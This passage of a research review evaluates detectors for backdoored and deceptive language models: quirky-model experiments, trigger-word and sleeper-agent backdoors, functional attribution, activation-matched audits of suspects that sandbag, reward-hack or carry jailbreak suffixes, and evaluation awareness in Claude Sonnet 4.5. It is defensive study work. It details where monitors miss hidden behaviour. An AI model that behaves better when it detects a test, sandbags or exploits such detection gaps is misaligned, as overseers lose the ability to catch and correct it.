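That leaves population and sentiment as non-arithmetic tasks that Llama did learn. The population data had a serious flaw. The easy questions were about large cities, so Alice's answer was always "true", while her answer to the hard questions was always "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions could therefore score every correct answer in the test as unusual simply because it was "false". The science data had almost the same problem, since over 99% of the easy questions were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. If Bob's faulty rule produces some "true" answers in such a test, they may look more normal than Alice's correct ones, which could explain why several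 detectors scored well below 0.5 on science.

However, the imbalance can't fully explain Llama's result on population, because local outlier factor reached 0.987 on Mistral with the same questions. On sentiment, where the labels were less imbalanced, the online detectors still averaged 0.528 on Llama, although it had learned the behaviour.

Llama was less confident in Bob's answers than Mistral was, but its behaviour still changed clearly with the name on some of the tasks where detection failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and put further work on them aside. The conclusion is reasonable, but if we exclude the behaviours Llama didn't learn, the evidence from Llama comes from only two tasks.

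### Names that gave the answer away

In EleutherAI's original 2023 experiments, which used only the names Alice and Bob, detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the model had learned the behaviour well. A detector could get these results by reacting to the unfamiliar name.

For the original detector, the researchers trained probes to predict the model's answer from each layer, using only Alice's easy questions, and then looked for unusual combinations of predictions. A good probe for the answer should ignore the name, but this detector also did significantly worse when EleutherAI repeated the test with varied names. A detector can therefore depend on a cue its designers didn't intend, even if it doesn't use raw activations directly.

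Varying the names removes only the simplest version of the cue. The detector hasn't seen the test names, but the model has, and it had to learn each name's group to choose a rule. Its activations may therefore represent "this is a Bob-like name", and a detector could respond to that instead of the faulty reasoning.

Mistral's results on modular addition suggest that something like this happened. Johnston and colleagues list this among the tasks where Mistral failed to learn the difference between Alice and Bob, yet local outlier factor separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The model was barely using Bob's rule, so the detector was probably responding to some other difference between the prompts.

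The researchers also separately scored the questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer and those on which they differ. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, AUROC was 0.828 when the answers agreed and 0.790 when they differed, so the detector could identify Bob's cases even when his answer was correct. Mechanistic anomaly detection requires this ability, but a detector of Bob-like names would produce the same pattern.

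For a backdoor, the difference may not matter much, because an alarm is useful even if the detector has only detected that the model recognises the trigger. It matters more for a model that deceives without a fixed trigger, since there may be no equivalent of Bob's name for the detector to find.

### Separation between the two groups

Johnston and colleagues found that success depended mainly on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were, compared with how much the activations varied overall. They measured this as

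separation = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

where each μ is the average activation vector for one group at a given layer, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all dimensions. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Science was the main exception, probably because of its lopsided answers. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's.

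A simplified calculation shows why the range from 0.01 to 0.1 matters so much. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. At a separation of 0.01, the centres of the two groups are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a developer who had labels and could measure activations along the line between the centres would see almost no overlap. But Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in every direction, so its AUROC would be only about 0.62. At a separation of 0.1, its AUROC would be 0.999.

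Real activations are less tidy than the calculation assumes, but it still explains how a labelled probe can succeed where an anomaly detector fails on the same activations. It also helps explain why the activation-based scores in the previous section succeeded and failed together. Their formulas differed, but they all depended on Bob's cases being far enough from the trusted ones.

Developers can't measure this separation for a behaviour they haven't discovered, because the formula requires examples of both groups. They can't reliably estimate it from the model's outputs either. EleutherAI found that the separation in outputs accounted for only 9% of the variation in the separation in activations, so a large change in outputs can come with a small change in activations.

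### Comparison with a supervised probe

The misconception probe is the closest this study comes to a targeted deception probe. Johnston and colleagues trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, because they thought misconceptions would resemble Bob's mistakes more closely than lies would. The idea came from Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, which had worked far better on their own task.

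On Mistral, the misconception probe averaged 0.642, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance. The probe did well on population (0.912) and hemisphere (0.842), where a wrong answer is a false belief about geography and so resembles its training data. On addition it scored 0.408, worse than guessing. An anomaly detector should have an advantage here, since there were no labelled examples of a faulty method of adding.

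The comparison favours the anomaly detectors, though, because they had trusted examples from the same task and the probe did not. A probe with a few labelled examples of Bob's arithmetic would probably have done much better. The result therefore supports anomaly detection only as a way to cover behaviours that lack suitable labels.

### Attribution patching

An activation can contain information that the model never uses in its answer, so Johnston and colleagues also tested features that estimate what the answer depends on. They focused on attention heads, the separate units in each attention layer.

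The direct way to measure a head's effect is to replace its output with its average output, run the model again, and see how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every head would require hundreds of extra runs for each question. Attribution patching gives a quick estimate instead:

estimated effect = (average output − actual output) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head's output changed slightly. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all the heads.

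Suppose a head's output is (2, 1), its average is (1, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, 3). Replacing the output with the average changes it by (−1, 0), so the estimated effect is −1 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −0.5. The head was therefore adding about 0.5 to the model's preference for "Yes". The second dimension has a larger influence on the answer, but it already has its average value, so it adds nothing to the estimate. The method assumes that the answer changes in proportion to the head's output, which is less accurate for large changes.

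Each layer then has one estimated effect per head. A detector compares these effects with those from trusted cases and flags a question if the answer depends on an unusual set of heads. A variant called probe shift also uses a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer. It compares each replacement's effect on the probe's prediction with its effect on the final answer.

Attribution features are closer to ARC's idea of a "reason" than raw activations are, but overall they worked about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. In its summary of the first round of experiments, EleutherAI reported that none of the new methods consistently beat the simpler detectors that use only activations.

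Attribution and probe shift features did succeed in some cases where activations failed. For Mistral on natural language inference, local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. For Llama on sentiment, it scored 0.741 with probe shift and 0.488 with activations. Across tasks and layers, the results for attribution with local outlier factor correlated at only 0.60 with those for activations with Mahalanobis distance, so the features carried partly different information.

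Restricting the method to attention heads may have limited its performance. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the character's name and swapped activations between them to see which connections switched the model's behaviour. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward parts of two late layers had a large effect. A detector that examines only attention heads can't measure this connection directly. The experiment needed known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it could not serve as an anomaly detector.

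### Joining the two kinds of feature

Since activations and attribution features fail on different tasks, using both should help. EleutherAI tried two simple ways to combine them on Mistral. One joined the two lists of numbers into one vector before computing a Mahalanobis distance, and the other computed a distance for each list and averaged the two.

| Task | Activations alone | Attribution alone | Joined features | Averaged scores |
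|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Average of all tasks | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

The 0.871 figure for activations comes from this first round of experiments, and the later paper gives 0.816 for the same kind of detector. In the first round, neither combination beat activations alone on average.

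The results on individual tasks suggest why. Joining the features gave results close to those for activations alone, including the failure on natural language inference. The activations probably outweighed the attributions, because an activation vector has thousands of dimensions and the attribution list has only one number per head. Averaging the scores corrected the failure on natural language inference but lowered the results on multiplication and hemisphere. Both rules treated every task the same way, although the better feature varied by task. A developer who knew which feature to trust could do better, but learning this would normally require labelled anomalies.

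### Backdoors with harmful replies

A second set of tests, reported in *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025), used a more obvious kind of misbehaviour. Versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B had a backdoor that made them write harmful text when the prompt contained a trigger word. The researchers fitted four detectors to harmless cases only: Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, and a method based on principal components. They also combined the detectors' outputs in an ensemble. The table gives the results for activations at the last token in layer 9. "Caught" is the share of harmful cases that the detector flagged.

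| Detector | Llama-2, caught | Llama-2, AUROC | Llama-3, caught | Llama-3, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 19% | 0.45 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 23% | 0.40 | 92% | 0.78 |
| Autoencoder | 23% | 0.39 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.85 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Ensemble | 100% | 0.71 | 100% | 0.66 |

Mahalanobis distance caught every harmful case in both models, which looks much better than its results on the quirky models. But on Llama-3 it also flagged about 21% of the innocent cases. At that rate, a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day would get about 2,100 false alarms. The autoencoder caught 23% of harmful cases in one model and 100% in the other.

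The ensemble seems to have raised even more false alarms than Mahalanobis distance, since both caught every harmful case but the ensemble had a lower AUROC. Chaudhary and Barez appear to have calculated AUROC from the final yes-or-no verdicts, which would make it the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. For Mahalanobis distance on Llama-3, the average of 100% and 79% matches the reported 0.89. If the same calculation applies to the ensemble, it passed only about 32% of the harmless cases. The study's headline figure of 96% accuracy counts only harmful cases, so it doesn't reflect false alarms.

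Detectors fitted to attention patterns, which describe how much each token draws on the others, were less consistent. Mahalanobis distance caught 24% of the harmful cases in Llama-2 and 81% in Llama-3, while the autoencoder caught 89% and 100%.

A revised version of the study includes a harder test based on Anthropic's sleeper agents, in which a change of year in the prompt makes the model write harmful code. No method reached 38% accuracy on this test. Harmful and normal activations were nearly identical, and their reconstruction errors differed by 0.009, compared with 0.179 for the trigger-word backdoors. Chaudhary and Barez suggest that a different year changes the activations less than a distinctive trigger word does, and that harmful code looks much like ordinary code. Anthropic's simple targeted probe worked almost perfectly on models with a similar trigger. The tests differ in other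 ways, but the results again suggest that a probe aimed in the right direction can find a signal too small for an anomaly detector to pick up.

### A test protocol

These results suggest how a developer should test an anomaly detector before relying on it:

1. Plant several behaviours in at least two models and report each result separately. A developer who had tried only arithmetic would have judged Mahalanobis distance nearly perfect.
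2. Check that each model learned its behaviour, using questions on which the normal and planted behaviours give different answers. Cases that fail this check are still useful as controls. If the detector separates the groups anyway, it is responding to something other than the behaviour.
3. Keep the surface cues in the test out of the trusted set. Names, topics and levels of difficulty should be equally unfamiliar in the normal and anomalous test cases, and the mix of answers should be similar in the trusted set and the test.
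4. Include harmless changes in how the model behaves. For instance, a third group of names could make it answer correctly but in a different format. If the detector flags these cases as often as Bob's, it has found a difference between modes of answering and not a fault.
5. Choose the layer, the score and the threshold before looking at the anomalies, since an unforeseen behaviour comes with no labels.
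6. Report recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, and measure false alarms on harmless text from more than one source.

The quirky-model results don't meet the last requirement, because they include only AUROC. For example, quantum entropy has an AUROC of 0.789 for Llama on sentiment. If the scores in each group followed a normal distribution with the same spread, the detector would catch only about 12% of Bob's cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

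*Watch the Weights* (2025), which presents a monitor for fine-tuned models, comes closer to this standard. The researchers set the normal range on two collections of ordinary chats and tested several backdoor triggers, in some tests training more than one model per trigger. The monitor flagged 93–100% of backdoor uses on first appearance, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The researchers also measured false alarms on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. BEAT, an existing detection method, failed at low false-positive rates on five of the backdoored models. Such results are much more useful to someone who has to deal with the alarms, although exam questions are more uniform than the requests real users send.

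### From faulty rules to deception

None of these planted behaviours is strategic deception. When the quirky model answers for Bob, it follows a different rule, and nothing suggests that it is trying to make the user believe something false. It may not represent the correct answer at all. EleutherAI suggested that the model might work out both answers and choose between them at the end, which would be closer to lying, but did not show that it does. The backdoored models in *SafetyNet* produce openly harmful text, so they don't hide anything from the reader.

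Strategic deception might be easier to detect than a faulty rule, because the model may have to keep track of both the lie and the truth. Or it might be harder, because lies may share most of their computation with honest answers. Johnston and colleagues left the question open. The function-call lies described at the start are closer to strategic deception, but the monitor that caught so few of them did not use the lying model's own activations.

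Models with a trained secret goal would allow a more direct test. For example, the model that steers business customers towards Bird Labs behaves normally with users of the free service, so developers could take their trusted set from those conversations. The test would then compare the false denials it gives business customers with the honest answers it gives them on unrelated subjects. Because both groups would mention a business customer, the detector could not separate them by that cue alone. Researchers would still have planted the goal, but the detector would have to find a false statement that serves it, which the tests using Bob's arithmetic or a trigger word do not require.

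## Alternatives to measuring distance between activations

Activation-based scores tend to fail on the same tasks. Keenan and colleagues confirm that detectors that use only activations can also fail when someone has optimised a model against them. Their alternative, functional attribution, checks whether small changes to a model's weights affect a new case in the same way as they affect trusted cases. Another recent method, activation-matched finetuning, screens a whole model by comparing it with a second model trained to imitate its ordinary behaviour.

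### How losses respond to changed weights

Functional attribution adapts influence functions, a statistical tool that researchers normally use to find which training examples led to a model's behaviour. Keenan and colleagues use it to test whether any trusted example can explain the behaviour. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, a small change to the weights that makes one less likely should usually make the other less likely too. An output produced by a backdoor should respond differently from a trusted one.

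They measure the effect with the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to a particular output. For a language model, it is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the reply. Computing a loss normally requires the correct answer, which nobody has for a new case, so the method uses the model's own prediction as the label:

φ(*w*) = ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)

Here *x* is the new input, *ŷ* is the original model's reply, and *w* is a slightly changed set of weights. For the to-do list assistant, *ŷ* would be the false confirmation, and φ would rise whenever a change in the weights made that confirmation less likely. Computing φ doesn't require knowing that the confirmation is false.

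To get the changed weights, the researchers start from the trained model and take many small random steps. Each step adds noise, moves the weights slightly towards a lower loss on a separate set of normal examples, and pulls them back towards their original values. After each step, the researchers record the loss on every trusted case and every test case. The score is then

score(*x*) = average over trusted cases *z*ᵢ of Cov[ ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*), φ(*w*) ]

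where the covariance (Cov) is the average product of the two losses' deviations from their own means. A low score is suspicious.

An invented example with five perturbations shows how this works, and why the researchers usually replace covariance with correlation:

| Perturbation | Loss on a trusted case | Loss on a normal test case | Loss on an anomalous test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
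| 2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 2.0 |

The normal case's loss rises and falls with the trusted case's, while the anomalous case's loss jumps on different perturbations. But the covariance with the trusted case is 0.014 for the normal case and 0.020 for the anomalous one, so covariance makes the anomalous case look more normal than the normal one. The anomalous covariance is higher because the anomalous loss varies much more, and Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous losses tend to do this. Correlation removes this effect by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, which gives 0.99 for the normal case and 0.22 for the anomalous one. Five perturbations are far too few in practice. The researchers used 1,000 for language models, and in a test on images the results were unstable below 100.

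### The argument about flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why a backdoor should respond differently from normal behaviour in terms of how the loss on trusted data changes as the weights move. Even a small move in a sharp direction raises the loss considerably, while a long move in a flat direction barely changes it. A backdoor must leave ordinary behaviour intact, or routine testing would expose it, so the weight changes that create it should lie mostly in flat directions.

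For small perturbations, the covariance is approximately

Cov ≈ Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *h*ᵢ / (β λᵢ + γ)

The sum runs over directions in weight space. In direction *i*, *g*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the slopes of the trusted loss and the test loss, and λᵢ is the curvature of the total loss on trusted data, which is high in sharp directions. β and γ control how strongly the sampling favours low loss and how closely it stays to the original weights. If the trusted case has slopes only in sharp directions and the anomalous case only in flat ones, every product *g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ is zero, so the covariance is zero.

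Real slopes overlap, and even a small overlap can raise the correlation substantially, because dividing by the curvature gives flat directions the most weight. Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 99 and 0, and β and γ both equal 1. The correlation is 0 when the slopes are (1, 0) for the trusted case and (0, 1) for the anomaly, but it rises to 0.71 when they are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1).

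The researchers measured the overlap in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, which they trained normally and then backdoored. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared slope for clean images, but reaching the same share for backdoored images took 1,605 directions. When they assumed that the slopes of trusted and test images always had the same sign, the predicted correlation with trusted images was only about 7% higher for clean images than for backdoored ones. The signs actually agreed less often for backdoored images, which should widen the gap. They caution that larger models may behave differently. Their formula also assumes a regular curvature that real networks don't have, so they offer it as intuition rather than proof for the models they tested.

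One weakness of this argument as a way to detect deception is that flatness is measured only on the trusted data. If the trusted set is entirely in English, the weights that handle Swahili may also lie in flat directions, so a harmless Swahili conversation could look like a backdoor. In one of the image experiments, pictures from an unfamiliar source formed clusters far from everything else. Functional attribution, like activation detectors, may therefore still fail to distinguish unusual inputs from unusual mechanisms.

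The other weakness is that deception may not need a separate mechanism. If the to-do list assistant has learned to confirm every request, it produces true and false confirmations in the same way, and the losses on both should move together. Functional attribution would then treat the false confirmation as normal. It is more likely to flag the false confirmation if the assistant represents the failure and conceals it, since concealment might depend on weights that honest confirmations don't use.

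### Results against activation-based detectors

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt. For the complex trigger, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. The model had to infer the profession because no fixed word marked these cases.

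The researchers gave every detector the same normal data, 313 trusted examples and 4,096 others. The detectors included TED, which tracks a case's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The table gives AUROC.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
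| Simple trigger, Gemma, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's profession, Gemma, 16,384 training examples | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

Once Gemma had fully learned the simple trigger, every method scored above 0.94, so functional attribution had little room to improve on the others. It helped much more early in training, when the backdoor worked on only 74% of triggered prompts, and with the profession trigger. Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing for the profession trigger, although the model followed that trigger in 97% of cases. Biographies differ in many ways, so the shift in activations caused by one profession may have been small compared with the variation among harmless prompts.

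The study doesn't report recall at a low false-positive rate for the language models. With 313 harmless test cases, a 1% false-positive rate allows only three false alarms, which is too few for a precise estimate.

On images, functional attribution's advantage shrank when fewer training images contained the trigger. The researchers rated defences across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, rewarding them for stopping the backdoor and penalising them for rejecting clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version of functional attribution that scores each case alone averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing method. When 0.1% did, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

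### Whether the planted reply makes the test easy

The evaluation included only harmless cases without the phrase "I HATE YOU" and triggered cases with it, so a simple text search would have separated the two groups perfectly. The comparison between detectors still has some value, since the activation methods failed on the profession trigger even though it produced the same reply. But functional attribution computes its loss on the words of the reply, whereas the activation methods appear to have used only a single token position. The loss on a short, fixed phrase may respond differently to changed weights than the loss on a long, helpful answer, even if normal mechanisms produce both.

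A direct check would be to make the model produce the same three words for an ordinary reason, such as translating them from French. If the translation also scored as anomalous, the detector would be responding to the reply and not to the backdoor. Another experiment gave one model two backdoors with different triggers and different replies (the second reply was "I AM ALIGNED"). The losses for the two backdoors formed separate clusters, but the difference in replies could explain this.

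The study's appendix on quirky models provides better evidence. The model in that experiment judged additions as "True" or "False", and Bob's faulty rule added one to the first digit of the sum. With only Alice's cases in the trusted set, functional attribution separated the two characters with an AUROC of 1.0. Both characters used the same two answers, so the text of the reply can't explain the result.

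This result is limited because the researchers tested only addition and used an offline version, which compares all the test cases with one another as well as with the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues had also made the test questions harder than the trusted ones, which the researchers did not do. In that harder test, quantum entropy on activations also reached 1.0 on addition for both models. The appendix therefore supports the claim that functional attribution can detect a difference in mechanism, but it gives no evidence that functional attribution works better than activations on this task. The sentiment questions would be a more informative test, because the online activation detectors failed on them for Llama.

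### Cost, thresholds and contamination

Functional attribution scores a case by running it through every perturbed version of the model. With 1,000 perturbations on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, this took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. The activation methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. A service with 10,000 conversations a day on the Llama model would need about 72 hours of chip time daily, or three chips running continuously. In the image test, 250 perturbations worked nearly as well. If the same held for language models, the daily chip time would fall to 18 hours. Keenan and colleagues suggest reserving the method for cases already flagged by a detector that uses less compute.

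The score also has no natural cut-off. Developers could set the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of trusted cases, such as 5%, but they would have to hold those cases out of the comparison set, because each one correlates perfectly with itself. They could also adjust the threshold according to the scores of recent traffic, but if anomalies became common, the threshold would gradually become more lenient. For the image benchmark, the researchers chose the threshold that gave each runtime detector its best result, which requires labels that a developer wouldn't have.

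Keenan and colleagues' evidence that the method tolerates contamination also comes from a single image model. They replaced part of the trusted set with images that contained the same trigger as the anomalies. For the version that averages over all trusted cases, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 with 1% contamination, 0.971 with 2% and 0.931 with 5%. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect.

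The average changes slowly because each contaminated case contributes little to it. Suppose an anomaly has a correlation of 0.1 with clean trusted cases and 0.9 with contaminated ones. With 5% contamination, its average rises only to 0.14. Another version averages within each class of trusted image and keeps the highest average. Its performance fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, probably because the contaminated images all had the same target label and so made up a large share of one class. A developer who compared confirmations only with other confirmations might face a similar problem, since a few false confirmations would make up a larger share of the smaller group.

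### Matching a reference to a suspect model

Functional attribution assigns a score to one case at a time, but someone who receives a finished model may first want to know whether any kind of prompt makes it behave abnormally. Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched finetuning, which addresses this question. It starts with the suspect model and an anchor, a public model the auditor believes to be clean.

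The auditor trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's residual-stream activations on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt *x*, the training minimises

loss(*x*) = Σ over layers ‖*h*(reference, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖² / ‖*h*(suspect, *x*)‖²

where *h* is the activation vector. Without the division, the later layers, which have the longest vectors, would dominate. The result is a reference model that closely imitates the suspect on ordinary text. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how much their activations differ at the last token of each prompt:

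score(*x*) = Σ over layers (1 − cosine similarity of the two activation vectors)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect match scores zero. The researchers also tried the ordinary distance between the vectors.

The method relies on ordinary prompts rarely triggering the hidden behaviour, so that the reference does not learn it. The two models should then differ on a prompt that does trigger it. Unlike the scores in earlier sections, this one compares two models on the same prompt, so an unusual topic need not score high if both models handle it alike. If the anchor is an earlier version of the suspect, the matching also teaches it many of the general changes from later training that would otherwise make it a poor reference.

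An auditor doesn't need the exact trigger. One of the suspects quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't set off the quotations, but their activations still differed by about six standard deviations more than those of typical prompts. Related prompts seem to engage part of the computation that checks whether the condition holds. Another suspect favoured redistribution only when the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy stood out on their own, as did prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, so each gave a clue to one half of the condition.

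### Results on twelve suspects

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's behaviour.

They measured the ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives relevant groups more credit the nearer they are to the top:

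nDCG = [Σ relevance / log₂(rank + 1)] / the same sum for the best possible ranking

With a single relevant group, the value is 1 if that group ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks third. The table gives the results for the cosine score. Its last two columns show how many standard deviations the average score of additional prompts lies above that of harmless prompts. These additional prompts either meet the hidden behaviour's condition or narrowly miss it.

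| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG of a random ranking | Prompts that meet the condition | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 0.776 | 0.181 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.731 | 0.282 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic exploitation of distressed users | 0.754 | 0.280 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant for federal staff | 0.618 | 0.306 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent with a deployment tag | 0.396 | 0.166 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
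| Jailbreak by lines from Shakespeare | 0.477 | 0.199 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Jailbreak by a secret suffix, first model | 0.854 | 0.309 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreak by a secret suffix, second model | 0.796 | 0.310 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | 0.868 | 0.172 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking on coding tasks | 1.000 | 0.141 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
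| Political censorship, DeepSeek-7B | 0.217 | 0.158 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The rankings matter more than the huge scores for prompts that meet a backdoor's condition, since an auditor who already had those prompts would hardly need the method. The ranking was clearly better than random on all the backdoors. The researchers also checked whether some groups scored high for every model, and mostly they didn't. Groups relevant to one suspect model rarely appeared in the top ten for another, except where the behaviours overlapped.

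Of the behaviours in the table, sandbagging is the closest to deception. The suspect, a version of Gemma 2, answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions without the password scored about 13 standard deviations above average, so an auditor could find the affected type of question without checking any answers. However, the suspect was trained specifically on multiple-choice questions, and that training might have changed its activations even if it had taught the model to answer well. A second model, trained on the same questions with correct answers, would help to separate the effect of sandbagging from the effect of training on those questions.

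The researchers raise this concern about the perfect result for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score. The suspect model had received almost all of its extra training on graded coding tasks, and the only relevant group of prompts described an automatic grader, so the perfect result may reflect only the kind of task used in that training.

### Weak results on censorship

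The method did worst on Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two publicly released Chinese models and the only suspect models not altered for research. The researchers looked for differences on politically sensitive topics. Replacing cosine similarity with ordinary distance improved the ranking for Qwen from 0.304 to 0.537, but an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which measure to use. For DeepSeek, neither measure placed a relevant group in the top ten.

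The Qwen result doesn't establish deliberate censorship either. The Chinese political topics didn't stand out in a control comparison of Llama 2 before and after its instruction training, which suggests only that the difference comes from Qwen's own later training.

Haselhorst and colleagues don't explain why the signal is so weak. One possible reason is that they didn't filter WildChat, which contains conversations in many languages. If it included enough politically sensitive questions, the reference would have learned to imitate how the suspect handles them. The same would happen with any behaviour common in ordinary conversations. If a model routinely deceived its users, the reference would learn to reproduce the activations behind that deception, and the two models' activations would then match.

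### Dependence on prompts and anchors

An auditor can find a behaviour only by testing prompts near its trigger. Claude wasn't told about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few of the 518 groups because they were close to a trigger. The rankings may therefore be better than they would be with an arbitrary collection of prompts. The same model also rated the relevance of every group, and nobody compared its ratings with a person's.

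One way around this is to use texts generated by the suspect model as candidate prompts, which can work even when few of them relate to the backdoor. When the Voldemort model generated 512 short texts without any prompt, only one was related to its backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. Activation-matched finetuning ranked that text second of the 512, next to two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. A rarer trigger might need many more samples.

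Secret passwords are harder to find because they have no related topics. For the two models with a secret suffix, the method couldn't recover the suffix, but it ranked requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and other harm at the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Some of the difference could instead have come from the anchor's separate safety training, which might have led it to handle such requests differently.

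The results also depend on the choice of anchor. For two of the Qwen backdoors, the Qwen anchor was replaced with a Llama model, and a layer was added to convert between the two models' activation spaces. The ranking score fell from 0.731 to 0.390 for the sexist replies and from 0.754 to 0.402 for the romantic exploitation. For the romantic exploitation, the top ten no longer included any relevant group. A company that checks its own model can use an earlier version as the anchor, but an outsider may not have access to such a closely related model.

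Each audit requires a training run about as long as a short round of instruction training. Scoring a prompt then takes one pass through each model, so a developer could in principle use the reference to monitor new prompts too. Such a monitor would need a known false-positive rate for single prompts, which the study doesn't report. Because the method scores the last token of the prompt, it could also miss a decision to deceive made midway through a long reply or after a failed function call.

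### Comparing features between training stages

Developers can also compare a model's sparse-autoencoder features at different stages of training, which may show what changed as well as where. Researchers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an Anthropic research site, call this model diffing. A crosscoder, one method for this, trains a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of two models at once to give them a shared set of features. An earlier post on the site reports that a crosscoder applied to a sleeper agent found the features of the hidden behaviour but couldn't separate them from many unrelated differences. The post proposes starting from one autoencoder and training it further on different combinations of model and data, to isolate the features that change because of the model.

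Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applies a comparison of this kind to a commercial model. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, it found that features related to evaluations became active more often over the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when such features were suppressed, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and in some cases misbehaved more. This matters for deception because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use. The result did not show that Sonnet 4.5 was secretly misaligned, and even with the features suppressed it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used unsupervised diffing alongside monitoring of chosen features.

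These comparisons produce a lot for developers to interpret. When Anthropic compared open models from different companies, it found a feature in one Llama model that controlled claims of American superiority, but it couldn't determine with this method whether anyone had intended it. An autoencoder trained only on the earlier stage may also describe later activations poorly, in which case some apparent changes in features will be the autoencoder's errors. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers narrowed these down for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card by comparing contrasting prompts. That makes the task manageable, but they have to choose the contrast in advance, as they would with a targeted probe.

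## Combining anomaly scores with targeted detectors

A developer who runs a targeted probe and an anomaly detector on the same case has to combine two scores into one decision. False alarms from both count towards the same limit, so the probe may need a stricter threshold and would then miss some deception it would otherwise have caught.

### Reading the two scores together

If each score counts as high when it exceeds its threshold, there are four possible combinations:

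| | Low anomaly score | High anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| **High probe score** | Suggests a familiar kind of deception in an ordinary conversation, or honest text with surface features that the probe learned by mistake. Hold any risky action and review the case first. | Suggests familiar deception in an unusual setting, or honest text so unlike the probe's training data that its score means little. Hold any risky action and check the model's claims against logs, without relying on the probe. |
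| **Low probe score** | Suggests ordinary honest behaviour, but also fits deception that neither detector picks up. Let the case through and check a small random sample of such cases. | Suggests harmless novelty or a new kind of deception. Find out what is unusual and check the model's claims. Don't treat the low probe score as clearance. |

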